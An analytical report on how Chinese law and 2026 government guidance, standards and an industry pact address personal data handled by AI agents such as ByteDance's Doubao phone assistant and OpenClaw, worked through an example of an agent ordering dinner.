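ByteDance responded in a white paper, which Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) translates into English. Phala sells secure computing, and its introduction praises the phone. ByteDance promises not to train models on users' sensitive data. It says it replaces account and device numbers with pseudonyms before some private requests reach the cloud, and asks for a second confirmation before high-risk actions such as financial transactions. The assistant's long-term memory is off by default, and users can exclude particular apps or delete entries. An industry expert cited by Sacks said that the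 phone uploads a screenshot for each step of a task that needs planning, but that the servers do not store it.

These protections are substantial if they work as described, but outsiders had little means of checking. A technique called remote attestation would let them verify what software ByteDance's servers were running. According to the white paper, the company was still building it.

Tencent said that Doubao's simulated taps had triggered WeChat's existing security controls and broken its rules against plug-ins and automated operation, and that it had not singled out the assistant. In January 2026 Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff that recording users' screens and uploading them to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible" (Zheng (2026), in *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration*). In the same talk he praised Alibaba for building its assistant, Qwen, into its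 own services.

### Privacy or rivalry?

Tencent had a commercial reason to object. Apps earn money from the time people spend in them, and people who let an agent order dinner spend less time there and see fewer advertisements. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, warned that agents would threaten that income. He was also surprised that ZTE had granted such broad access without the app developers' consent. Tencent was also developing a competing product. By June 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report that Cheng cites, it had finished testing a prototype agent inside WeChat that could use millions of mini-programs, for instance to find a café and order a drink.

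The banks' security concerns are more credible, since they had less to lose from a rival shopping assistant. They could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, which makes fraud harder to detect. Uploading users' screens is also a privacy risk, regardless of who complains about it.

WeChat's ban on automated operation, however, goes further than Ma's complaint. An agent that processed every screenshot on the phone itself and sent nothing to the cloud would meet his objection but still break the rule. The rule therefore protects Tencent's control of WeChat as well as users' privacy.

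This reflects a disagreement about whose permission an agent needs. Liu Xiaochun, a law professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that the user's explicit authorisation is enough, as long as the handling of personal information follows the rules. The software association took a similar position in its October standard, under which apps should not demand extra authorisation that interferes with the user's control. Yang, the Beijing lawyer, argued that the agent also needs the app's consent, and compared unauthorised assistants to parasites living off the apps' work.

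Tencent based its policy on Yang's position. In June 2026 WeChat began to accept requests from phone makers' assistants through an official interface that requires permission from both the user and WeChat. Honor was the first brand to join, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers’ AI Assistants* (2026). Cheng also names Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, but not ZTE. The assistants could start calls and send messages, which is far less than Doubao had offered. Users gain privacy, because the assistant no longer has to read the chat window, but they have less choice. Neither theory of consent helps Chen, whose messages may be on the screen and whom nobody has asked for permission.

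### OpenClaw and the official warnings

OpenClaw raised the same questions without a dispute between two companies. The free, open-source agent appeared in November 2025. It runs on a user's own computer or a rented cloud server and can handle email, shop online and open files. Chinese users nicknamed it the "lobster" after its logo. By March 2026, individuals, companies and local governments across China were adopting it, according to MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026). By then, the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation.

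Official warnings followed within two weeks. On 10 March China's national computer emergency response team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026) and said improper installation had already caused serious security problems (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). The next day a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" that covered personal assistants among other uses (Caixin Global, 2026, *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw*). A centre under the public security ministry also issued a warning, followed by the state security ministry.

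Older versions of the program accepted connections from any network by default, although they only needed to accept them from the same computer, and did not ask for a password. SecurityScorecard, a security firm, counted more than 135,000 copies exposed to the internet in February, and the university notice later gave a figure above 340,000. Strangers can reach an exposed copy, but they have not necessarily broken into it. According to the college's guide, at least 110 vulnerabilities had been disclosed by the end of February. Some people also paid strangers to install the program, which gave those strangers access to their computers.

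OpenClaw's developers published security documentation and a guide to tightening the settings, but better settings would not solve everything. Trend Micro, which sells security products, argues in *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* that all agents carry risks of unintended actions and data theft, and that OpenClaw's memory and broad permissions amplify them. There was concern outside China too. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* in May 2026.

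Doubao phone users could at least hold ByteDance to its white paper. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home becomes its operator, and no company has promised anything about the whole system. The cloud host and the model's supplier each handle part of the data. The emergency response team and an industry association therefore gave separate advice to individuals, businesses, cloud providers and developers in guidelines released on 22 March (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The guidelines advise cloud providers to assess their services' security and strengthen the basic protections on their servers.

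According to China Services Info, which carried the same article, individuals should install the agent only on a separate device or in an isolated part of a computer, and keep sensitive personal data out of it. A user who followed that advice strictly could not give OpenClaw her bank card or tell it about Chen's allergy, so she would have to finish the dinner order herself.

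## The law and government guidance in place by early July 2026

Chinese law already applied to most of what an agent does when it orders dinner, although its drafters were not thinking of agents. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Later rules, such as the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection. Zhao (2026) writes in *China's new AI rules* that they gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. Between May and early July 2026, the authorities added a policy document, a series of technical standards and a security guideline. None of these carries its own penalties, so a regulator that wanted to fine a company for what its agent did with personal data still had to rely mainly on the PIPL.

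### What the PIPL requires

Most of the duties fall on whoever decides why and how to handle personal information. The English translation by Creemers and Webster (2021), *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, calls this party the "handler". The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) uses "processor". This can confuse readers who know European law, where a processor is a company that works on someone else's instructions. The PIPL calls such a company an "entrusted person". Handling includes collecting, storing, using, transmitting and deleting data, so an agent company handles personal information when it takes a screenshot and when it sends one to the cloud.

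A handler needs a legal ground to process personal information. Article 13 lists seven, starting with consent. Others include necessity for a contract with the person, a legal obligation, an emergency, and reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public. In his slides *個人信息保護法的亮點與適用*, the civil law scholar Wang Liming describes these other grounds as exceptions to a system built around notice and consent. Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit, and people can withdraw it. A company may not turn away someone who refuses consent, unless it needs the data to provide the service.

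The main duties that bear on agents are these:

| Subject | Articles | What the handler must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum necessity | 6 | Have a clear and reasonable purpose, collect as little as that purpose needs, and choose the method that affects people least |
| Notice | 17 | Tell people in advance who is handling their data, why, how, which kinds, and for how long |
| Joint handling | 20 | Agree with the other handler on who does what; the two share liability for harm |
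| Contractors | 21 | Fix the purpose, method and time limit in a contract, and supervise the contractor |
| Passing data to another handler | 23 | Name the recipient and its purpose, and get separate consent |
| Automated decisions | 24 | Keep them transparent and fair; explain those with a major effect and let people refuse them |
| Sensitive personal information | 28–30 | Have a specific purpose and a real need, protect the data strictly, explain the effects, and get separate consent |
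| Keeping and deleting data | 19, 47 | Keep data for the shortest time necessary, and delete it unprompted once the purpose is achieved or the person withdraws consent |
| Impact assessment | 55–56 | Assess the risks before handling sensitive data, automating decisions, or using contractors, and keep the report for at least three years |

Some of these duties overlap with later industry pledges. For example, Article 24 already prohibited "unreasonable" price differences based on automated decisions, and the Internet Society of China asked platforms to avoid such differences in its April 2026 pricing initiative.

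For an ordinary violation, regulators order the company to correct the problem and to suspend or end the app's service, and they confiscate any unlawful income. They can fine the company up to 1 million yuan only if it refuses to correct the problem. In serious cases, provincial or national authorities can fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. The statute does not specify which limit applies, but 5% is the higher limit for companies with revenue above 1 billion yuan, including Tencent and Alibaba. The authorities can also halt the company's business, fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each, and bar them from senior posts for a time.

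Under Article 69, a company must compensate people harmed by its violation unless it proves that it was not at fault. This helps users, who cannot inspect a company's servers. But the article presumes only fault, so if an insurer learned of Chen's peanut allergy, he would still have to show that the information came from the agent company and not from the restaurant. When a violation affects many people, prosecutors and certain consumer organisations can also sue.

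### The dinner order under the PIPL

Suppose again that the user asks her phone to order dinner for herself and Chen from the usual place, and that one company runs the agent and rents the cloud model from another.

The agent company should tell the user what it collects and why before she makes her request. It probably doesn't need her consent to process the words of the request, because it must process them to perform its contract with her. Chen's name is also personal information, but he has no contract with the company.

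**Finding the address.** The agent may read the message that contains Chen's address, but minimum necessity weighs against uploading the rest of the chat list. Article 6 also requires the method that affects people least. This favors using an official interface instead of screenshots where one exists, or masking the other chats before an image leaves the phone. Masking reduced the agents' performance only slightly in Cen and colleagues' test, so a company would struggle to argue that it was impractical.

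The model supplier can receive the screenshot as a contractor if it only follows instructions and returns or deletes the data when the contract ends. If it also keeps the image to train its own models, it is a handler because it has chosen its own purpose for the data. The agent company would then need separate consent to pass the image on.

When the agent opens the delivery app and fills in the order, the delivery company is a separate handler with its own customer relationship. It needs the dishes, the address and a phone number. Chen's allergy is health data, which counts as sensitive personal information and requires Chen's own separate consent. If the user had typed the allergy into the form herself, the law would not have applied to her, because Article 72 exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs.

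Card and account details are sensitive too. Agreeing to a price by tapping "Pay 86 yuan" does not show that a user also agreed to send a picture of her bank balance to a server. To get separate consent for that, the company would have to describe the data and ask about it specifically. It could avoid needing that consent by having the agent stop taking screenshots on payment pages.

**Tracking the delivery.** The courier's movements count as location data, another sensitive category. The courier's employer may have a legal ground for showing them to the customer, but the agent company needs its own ground to upload them. Once the food arrives, the order's purpose is complete, and the agent company should delete the screenshots and Chen's address unless it has another lawful purpose for keeping them. Keeping a note in the agent's memory that Chen cannot eat peanuts would need a separate justification,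 such as a memory function that the user switched on, though Chen still would not have consented.

The law defines automated decision-making as using a program to assess someone's habits, interests, health or finances and decide on that basis. Tapping through an app does not fit this definition well, but working out "the usual place" from a year of orders fits better, so the duties of transparency and fairness would apply to it. The rights to an explanation and to refuse cover only decisions with a major influence on a person's interests, so they matter more for an agent that screens loan applicants than for one that orders a meal.

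The company also needs to do an impact assessment before launch, because the product handles sensitive data and relies on a contractor. It has to assess whether the purpose and method of handling the data are necessary. This is manageable for an app with one function but harder for a general agent, because the company has to assess tasks that its users have not thought of yet.

### Where the law fits agents badly

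#### Consent before the agent has chosen its steps

Under the law, a company is supposed to explain what it will do and then do it. But an agent works out its steps after receiving a request. When a user sets up the agent, the company cannot tell her, for example, which restaurant will receive her data, yet Article 23 requires the company to name each recipient when it passes data to another handler.

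A company could argue that it doesn't need consent for this because placing the order is necessary to perform its contract with the user, and the last paragraph of Article 13 lifts the consent requirement when one of the other grounds applies. Wang's description of those grounds as exceptions supports this reading. The opposing argument is that Articles 23 and 29 are special rules for riskier situations. They require separate consent without repeating the exceptions, and would protect people much less if a company could avoid them by writing a broad contract.

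The contract argument is reasonable for the address and the dishes, which the restaurant needs. It does not extend to everything else on the screen, because that legal ground covers only what is necessary for the contract. So on either reading, the company would have trouble defending the upload of a whole chat list.

#### Purposes that change during the task

Under Article 14, a company that relies on consent must obtain it again when the purpose of processing, the method or the kinds of data change. This rule could apply if a user's usual restaurant is closed and the agent looks for another, searching her chats for recommendations and opening her health app to see whether she is on a diet.

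If the purpose is "order dinner", it has not changed, although the health data is a new category and would still require fresh consent. If the purpose is "carry out the user's instructions", almost nothing an agent does would change it. That broad reading is convenient for companies but hard to reconcile with Article 6, which requires a clear purpose. If every step counted as a new purpose, the agent would have to interrupt the user so often that she might start approving requests without looking at them.

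One compromise is to ask the user again only when the agent seeks a new kind of data or would share data with a new recipient. Li and Chen (2025), in *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理*, propose similar technical rules for managing a user's authorisation dynamically. They write about agents with physical bodies, such as service robots, which they argue weaken the mechanisms people use to control their information. An agent on a phone poses the same difficulty, though a robot with cameras in someone's home collects more data that nobody asked it to collect.

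#### Bystanders

Chen, the courier and the friends whose messages appeared on the screen pose the hardest problem. The contract ground does not cover them, because the Chinese text requires the individual to be an actual party to the contract. Creemers and Webster's translation uses the looser phrase "interested party", which might seem to include the person who will eat the dinner. The ground for disclosed information does not help either, because the Chinese term, 公开, means making something public, and Chen sent his address in a private message.

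A company might instead rely on the exemption for personal and family affairs. It would argue that the user is handling Chen's data and the agent is just the user's tool, like a keyboard or an email program. The counterargument is that Article 72 exempts "natural persons", and a company is not one. A company that receives Chen's messages on its servers and decides how long to keep them is making decisions about the data that the user did not make.

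The tool argument is persuasive for software that runs entirely on the user's own device. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with a model on the same computer is probably exempt. Once screenshots reach a company's server, the counterargument follows the text more closely. But the result is awkward, because the company has no sensible way of asking Chen for permission to use his phone number without first using it to contact him. In practice, the company can best protect bystanders by collecting less data about them and deleting it quickly.

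#### Several companies, one task

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (私隱專員公署) stated in August 2026 that AI agents are not legal persons and that the organisations using them remain accountable. This guidance concerned Hong Kong's own privacy ordinance, but the PIPL leads to the same conclusion because it defines handlers as organisations and individuals. That conclusion does not settle which company is responsible.

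On the Doubao phone, for example, ZTE gave the assistant its system permission and ByteDance ran the assistant. If they jointly decided the purpose and method of handling users' data, Article 20 makes them jointly liable, and a user can take her request to either. If ZTE only supplied a phone and a permission, ByteDance may be the sole handler. Which case applies depends on contracts and technical choices that a user does not see. Treating the user herself as the handler, on the grounds that she chose the purpose and the companies are her contractors, would be absurd for a consumer, because Article 21 would then expect her to sign a data agreement with ByteDance and supervise its servers.

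Li and Chen also warn that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for what an embodied agent does. They want the companies involved to have a "bundle of duties" to match individuals' bundle of rights. In its *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026), the consultancy Frost & Sullivan places more of the blame on agents that read screens and simulate taps. It argues that these agents bypass the platforms' interfaces, along with the existing permissions and lines of responsibility. That is a fair criticism of Doubao's original design, but an official interface would only produce clearer records of who sent what, and would not settle which company had decided to send it.

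#### Does the app have to agree?

The PIPL gives good support to Liu Xiaochun's side of the dispute over whether an agent needs the app's permission as well as the user's. Liu thinks the user's authorisation is enough. The law requires the consent of the person whose information it is, and never mentions the consent of the app that stores it. Article 45 also obliges companies to provide a way for people to transfer their data to a recipient of their choice, subject to conditions that the CAC sets.

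Tencent can cite Article 51, which requires handlers to prevent unauthorised access. WeChat holds Chen's messages as well as the user's, and she cannot authorise access on his behalf. Tencent therefore has a statutory reason to inspect what agents do in WeChat and to block unsafe ones. But this duty to keep data secure is narrower than a right to refuse any agent Tencent dislikes. Whether Tencent can ban automated operation through its terms of service depends mainly on contract and competition law.

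### The Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026

The CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions two months before the July pact. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) has 38 numbered items. About ten concern safety and governance, and most of the rest promote agents in fields from farming to the courts.

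#### User authorisation

The sixth item comes closest to addressing the problem of consent. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it, and the agent must stay within what they authorised.

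In the dinner order, the agent could be allowed to choose which button to press, while payment would presumably need authorisation. It is unclear where reading the chat list belongs, because the Opinions do not sort particular actions into the three groups or name anyone to do so. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, raises the same kind of question about deleting files, emailing customers and approving loans, and expects that such product features will increasingly become matters for regulators.

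The item is useful because it treats authorisation as something that continues during a task, whereas the PIPL mostly deals with it at the start. But the item protects only users, so it gives Chen, who is not a user, no say.

#### Data protection

The Opinions add little to the PIPL on personal data. They call for research into protecting personal information, managing permissions and detecting attacks, and for guarding against privacy leaks. They also call for stronger security when agents connect to models, outside services and plug-ins, and suggest using blockchain to keep verifiable records of what agents do in important settings. They set no new limit on what an agent may collect, no deadline for deleting its memory, and no rule on screenshots.

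The state will supervise agents more strictly in sensitive sectors, where the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, oversight is to rely on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform management and industry self-regulation.

A dinner-ordering agent would most likely fall into the lighter group, and another item encourages agents for online shopping, navigation and paying bills. Yet such an agent may handle more sensitive information in a week than a specialised agent in a regulated industry, such as the factory agent that aligns battery covers. The Opinions allow regulators to consider "potential impacts" along with the setting, so regulators could move a phone agent into the stricter group if they decided that access to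 someone's whole digital life is a serious impact in itself.

#### Self-regulation

The thirteenth item encourages industry associations and major companies to write self-regulatory rules together and lists four subjects: whether agents' functions are compliant, algorithm governance, intellectual property and fair competition. Personal information is not among them, but it comes up in the next sentence, which asks agent platforms and service providers to adopt fair user agreements and privacy policies that set out each side's rights and responsibilities. A pact devoted to personal information therefore fits the general request but goes beyond the four listed subjects.

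The fourteenth item suggests that industry bodies run voluntary credit evaluations of companies in the AI agent business. They could mark a company down for abusing the technology, false advertising or hiding defects, and apply "lawful disciplinary actions". This might give an association somewhat more leverage than expelling a member, if customers or investors paid attention to the ratings, but the companies with the most to hide could decline to take part because the evaluations are voluntary.

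#### The CAC's explanation and the document's force

The CAC official who explained the document to the press counted privacy leaks among the risks but did not mention personal information when summarising its requirements. The summary covered managing permissions, controlling agents' behaviour, and securing agents and their supply chains. In Geopolitechs' translation, the official wanted agents to be "allowed to develop dynamically" and "well regulated". On self-regulation, the official hoped that companies, industry organisations and research institutions would strengthen their sense of responsibility and write rules jointly. Asked about next steps, the official promised supporting policies and monitoring but gave no date for either.

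Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which is fair. Like any policy opinion, the document creates no penalties, and many of its verbs are soft, such as "explore", "encourage" and "guide". Even the filing, testing and recall measures for sensitive sectors are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so regulators would need to find their authority elsewhere. One possible source is Article 62 of the PIPL, which requires the CAC to organise specialised rules and standards on personal information for new technologies, including AI.

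### The June standards on connecting agents

On 26 June 2026 China's standards administration announced the seven standards on connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. At least one part was ready earlier, since the catalogue entry in PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the document on identity codes to 22 May. The standards are mainly meant to make agents from different companies compatible. The state broadcaster emphasised lower development costs and faster product launches, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026).

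The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) explains how the identity system works. A developer applies to a registration service, which verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues digital credentials. The service can later update, suspend, restore or revoke the registration. When one agent requests something from another, both must first prove their identities. The credentials then help determine what the requesting agent may access.

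With such a system, a delivery company could tell an agent from a customer, which WeChat and the banks could not do with Doubao's simulated taps. An investigator could also find out which agent had made a request if something went wrong. But an agent that operates apps through the screen does not have to identify itself, so the standards help mainly with agents that use official interfaces.

They also do less for privacy than the phrase "digital ID card" may suggest. The ministry's explanation covers who may connect, but not which personal data an agent may then request or how long it may keep that data, so a verified agent can still ask for too much. They may also create a new risk. If each user has her own registered agent, companies could use its code like a permanent customer number to link her activity across services. The code would then itself be personal information under the PIPL.

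The GB/Z label marks the series as "guiding technical documents", which companies may follow or ignore. It carries less weight than GB/T, which marks recommended national standards, and much less than GB, which marks mandatory ones. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin for European companies, the standards administration plans to make the part on identity codes mandatory after pilot users have tested it. 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that a first group of pilot users, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, was approved in December 2025. SESEC advises European companies to prepare, since an agent without a Chinese identifier might eventually be unable to operate legally in China.

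### The 1 July guideline on deploying and using agents

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its security guidelines for deploying and using agents on 1 July 2026, shortly before the China Internet Conference. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, says the guidelines help individuals and organisations assess, install, run and remove agents. They are meant to be in line with the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the regulations on network data. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) specifies that they cover agents built on large models.

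The Hong Kong commissioner's checklist was prepared with reference to the TC260 document and gives an idea of that document's practical advice, though the commissioner adapted the checklist to Hong Kong law and may have changed or added items. Under the checklist, users should get the files from official channels and choose a suitable model before installing an agent. During installation, they should turn on logging, check where plug-ins come from, restrict the files and systems the agent can reach, and never give it administrator rights. They should define high-risk operations in advance. Later, they should review the agent's long-term memory by hand, promptly withdraw permissions for sensitive actions, and clear out old conversations. When they remove the agent, they should clean up the environment it ran in.

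This is sensible advice for an office that installs OpenClaw, and much of it would have prevented the problems that Chinese agencies warned about in March. It is less suited to the owner of an AI phone, who cannot choose the model or turn on server logs and may not be able to see which permissions the manufacturer granted. She could delete the note about Chen's allergy from the agent's memory only if she knew it was there. For a phone agent, the company is much better placed than the user to take most of these precautions.

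The guideline is not binding. Another guideline in the same series, TC260's draft *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes such guidelines in its foreword as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. Companies help write these guidelines. Volcengine, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group were among the drafting organisations for that document, which concerns the safe use of AI in general.

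A guideline can still matter in a dispute under the PIPL. The law requires handlers to take "necessary measures" to keep data secure but doesn't list them all, and a company must prove it was not at fault to avoid paying compensation. If the company gave its agent administrator rights and kept no logs, a claimant could cite published advice against doing so. A court would not have to treat the guideline as the standard of reasonable care, but the company would need to explain why it had not followed the advice.

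## The pact of July 2026: text, signatories and obligations

In May 2026 the Implementation Opinions asked industry associations and major companies to write their own rules, and two months later the Internet Society of China released the July pact. Its contents are only partly known. The launch reports by TechNode, 雷峰网 and 凤凰网科技 are a few paragraphs each, and none quotes an article of the pact or lists all 31 signatories. No public copy of the text seems easy to find, though TechNode cites a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, which may have published more.

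Most of the detail comes from two speakers. Wei Ran, chief engineer of CAICT, explained the pact at the launch. Xu Peng is chief executive of Lianshang (连尚集团), a signatory best known for an app that helps people connect to Wi-Fi.

The two Chinese reports are probably not independent. They share several phrases almost word for word, and Xu is the only company representative in either. The headline in 凤凰网科技 names Lianshang but not the far larger Tencent and Baidu. Both reports may therefore draw on a Lianshang press release. They could still be accurate, but a company that wants credit for signing has little reason to point out a weak clause.

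### The release and its date

The society released the pact at a forum on internet users' rights and the protection of personal information, one of more than 20 forums at the 2026 China Internet Conference. 雷峰网 lists officials from the industry ministry, the national market regulator and CAICT in the audience, but doesn't name them or report any remarks from them. The list doesn't include the CAC, which coordinates enforcement of the PIPL, but it is open-ended, so someone from the CAC may have been there. Still, the listed guests fit the society's long-standing ties to the industry ministry.

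凤凰网科技 dates the forum to Monday 13 July in an article posted at 11:02 that morning. According to People's Daily Online's *25th China Internet Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2026), the conference was due to end the previous week. 王 and 张's newspaper report also describes a three-day event.

The society most likely released the pact between 8 and 10 July, and 凤凰网科技 gave the date of the news as the date of the event. TechNode and 雷峰网 also published their reports on 13 July, but neither gives a date for the forum. A separate session on Monday 13 July is possible, though neither People's Daily Online nor 王 and 张 mention one.

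### Who signed

Together, the launch reports name six of the 31 companies. TechNode lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine, and the two Chinese reports add Meituan and Lianshang. They describe all 31 as the "first batch", so the society presumably expects more to join.

| Signatory | Its connection with agents |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Runs WeChat, which began admitting phone makers' assistants in June 2026; has tested its own agent inside WeChat |
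| Alibaba | Has built its assistant, Qwen, into its own services |
| Baidu | Develops the Ernie models and runs a mini-program platform |
| Volcengine | ByteDance's cloud arm, which sells computing and AI models to other companies |
| Meituan | Delivers food, so it receives orders that agents place |
| Lianshang | Has an "AI agent business", according to Xu, but the reports do not describe its products |

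For the dinner order, Alibaba or Tencent could run the agent, Volcengine could supply the cloud model that reads the screenshots, and Meituan could receive the order. If all of them followed the same rules, the user's data would have some protection at each company. A pact that only agent developers signed would not cover the companies that receive the orders.

It is unclear whether the pact covers the Doubao phone's assistant. TechNode names Volcengine as a signatory, but not ByteDance, which launched the assistant. Volcengine may have signed for the whole ByteDance group. If it signed only for itself, the pact covers a cloud business that serves other companies and might not cover the assistant. The pact's text or the full list of signatories would probably settle this. A week before its report on the pact, TechNode also reported in a headline that Doubao and Qwen would shut down AI agent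 features on 15 July.

None of the launch reports names a phone maker. Phone makers decide which system permissions an agent gets, as ZTE did for Doubao's assistant. They can also decide whether users may turn off the accessibility permission. If no phone maker signed, the signatories could limit how they use screenshots but not who can take them.

However, 25 names are missing, so no company can be ruled out. Huawei, Xiaomi or ZTE could be among them, as could model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi helped to draft the broader pact on agents in November, and 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names most of its 20 founding organisations. Phone makers were evidently willing to join a pact on agents by then, which makes it a little more plausible that some had signed in July. The November list has Douyin, ByteDance's video business, where the July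 reports have Volcengine.

### What they promised, compared with the law

The clearest commitment is to control risks along the "whole chain" of data handling. According to 凤凰网科技, Wei said companies must set up such controls for collecting, storing and processing data. 雷峰网 says the signatories will set up these controls, but attributes to Wei only a general appeal to protect personal information while innovating. The two versions are compatible, but it isn't certain that the wording comes from the pact.

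The English word "processing" can also mislead because it translates two Chinese terms. The PIPL uses 处理 for everything a company might do with personal information, and Article 4 gives eight examples. The reports of the pact use 加工, which is only one of the eight and means working on data, for instance by sorting or analysing it. The three stages in the reports are all among the eight, and the other five are using data, transmitting it, providing it to others, making it public and deleting it.

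The missing stages matter for agents. In the dinner order, the agent transmits screenshots to the cloud and gives Chen's phone number to the restaurant, and somebody should later delete the note about his allergy. The phrase "whole chain" suggests the drafters meant to cover these steps too, and the Chinese reports end their list with a word meaning "and so on". TechNode's summary adds one more stage, describing the pact's aim as standardising how agents collect, process and use personal data.

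Xu also made a broader promise that his own company, Lianshang, would build a system for managing personal information across an agent's entire life cycle, presumably from design to retirement. He said this would closely follow the pact's rules, so the pact may contain a similar requirement, but he could also have been describing Lianshang's own plans.

| Reported commitment | Closest duty in the PIPL | How they compare |
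|---|---|---|
| Risk controls for collecting, storing and processing data (Wei, in 凤凰网科技) | Security measures and internal rules (Article 51); impact assessments (Articles 55–56) | Repeats the law, unless the text names particular controls |
| Standard ways for agents to collect, process and use data (TechNode) | Minimum necessity, legal grounds and notice (Articles 6, 13 and 17) | Could make the law more specific, but TechNode gives no details |
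| A management system for an agent's whole life cycle (Xu, in 雷峰网) | Internal management rules (Article 51); regular compliance audits (Article 54) | Mostly repeats the law, but applies it product by product |

Article 51 already requires companies to write internal rules, sort the data they hold by type, limit staff access to it, use measures such as encryption, and prepare for emergencies. A company with none of these measures in July 2026 was already breaking the law before signing the pact. Asia Growth Partners' *Personal Information Protection Law*, an overview for businesses, describes the aim as preventing leaks, misuse and unauthorised access.

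Small companies have these duties as well. In July 2026 the CAC and the public security ministry published simplified rules for anyone handling the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, which 第一财经's *国家网信办、公安部联合公布《小型个人信息处理者个人信息保护简化措施规定》* (2026) summarises. From 1 September these small handlers could use simpler methods for management systems, audits, impact assessments and dealing with leaks. A small company with a valid privacy certificate can skip the audits, but it must still have a management system. Lianshang's promise to build such a system therefore commits it to something the law expects of much smaller businesses.

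Restating a duty can still have some value. The PIPL does not mention agents, and a company might argue that its agent is only a tool and that the user alone handles the data. That argument would sound weaker from a company that had publicly accepted responsibility for personal information in agents. Wei's emphasis on controls "at the source" could also favour collecting less data over guarding it more closely, and collecting less protects bystanders like Chen better.

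However, the known commitments, like the AI safety commitments of December 2024, are too general to guarantee that. A company could upload a user's entire chat list, encrypt it and still claim to have kept its promise. Article 6 of the PIPL is stricter on this point than the reported commitment.

Certain clauses would show that the pact adds to existing law. The PIPL requires companies to keep data only for the shortest time necessary but sets no number of days, so a fixed deadline for deleting screenshots would make the law more specific, as would a rule that agents stop taking screenshots on payment pages. A promise to mask other people's messages even when an agent runs entirely on the user's own phone would probably go beyond the law, which exempts personal and family affairs. The launch reports mention no such clauses. The reports are short and may have left them out, but a concrete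 limit would have been the most newsworthy part of the pact, and Xu would have had good reason to publicize it.

### Monitoring, complaints and penalties

The reports do not describe any way of checking whether the signatories keep their promises. They mention no complaints channel for users, no penalty and no procedure for leaving, though the text of the pact may cover some of these. The society's 2002 pledge let signatories report one another and leave whenever they liked, and its heaviest penalty was expulsion. If the July pact follows that model, users would again have no formal way to start an investigation.

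Press reports of two later pacts on agents were more informative. In August, under the central bank's guidance, the Payment & Clearing Association of China released a pact on payments by agents. Its members must set up a way to handle complaints, let customers switch the agent off easily, and report to the association before launching agents that start payments on their own, according to 吴's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026). The founders of the November pact at least promised to accept oversight from industry bodies and the public. Journalists tend to report such terms when organisers announce them, so their silence in July is weak evidence that the society had nothing similar to announce.

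The society's working group on the "agent internet" could do the checking, since it includes a team for assessing whether agents are trustworthy. But nobody at the launch appears to have given the group any role in supervising the pact. Pei Wei, the society's deputy secretary-general, spoke about the group at another forum on 8 July. She admitted that agents did not operate transparently enough and that the mechanisms for protecting users' rights still needed work, according to 环球网.

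Article 58 of the PIPL already requires the largest internet platforms to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how they protect personal information. The platforms must also publish regular reports on that protection. These duties presumably apply to Tencent and Alibaba. A pact could build on them with little extra work by asking each signatory to include a chapter on its agents in the report, with figures such as how many screenshots left users' phones and how long the company kept them. For smaller signatories, which Article 58 doesn't cover, this would be a new duty.

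For now, the pressure on companies comes from regulators. In 2025, the authorities publicly named more than 1,100 apps and software kits for breaking the rules on personal information, according to a report released at the conference and cited in a second article on the event, written by 张 alone. Investigators also checked over 2,000 facial-recognition systems and mini-programs. Companies can be inspected whether or not they have signed a pact.

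### The pact on mini-programs

The society released a second self-regulatory pact at the same time, on mini-programs, the small applications that run inside a larger one such as WeChat or Alipay. TechNode reports that Tencent, Ant Group (which runs Alipay), Baidu and other platform operators signed it, but does not give its terms. Users can open a mini-program without installing anything, so they may give their phone number to a restaurant's mini-program once and then forget about it.

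Recent privacy violations by mobile apps help explain the pact's timing. On 3 June a national cybersecurity notification centre named 71 mobile applications for illegally collecting or using personal information, 41 of them WeChat mini-programs. The *Workers' Daily* commentary *小程序不是侵犯隐私的“法外之地”* (2026) describes the usual faults: some mini-programs ticked the consent box for users in advance, others were vague about what data their third-party plug-ins collected, and some passed sensitive information to other companies without asking.

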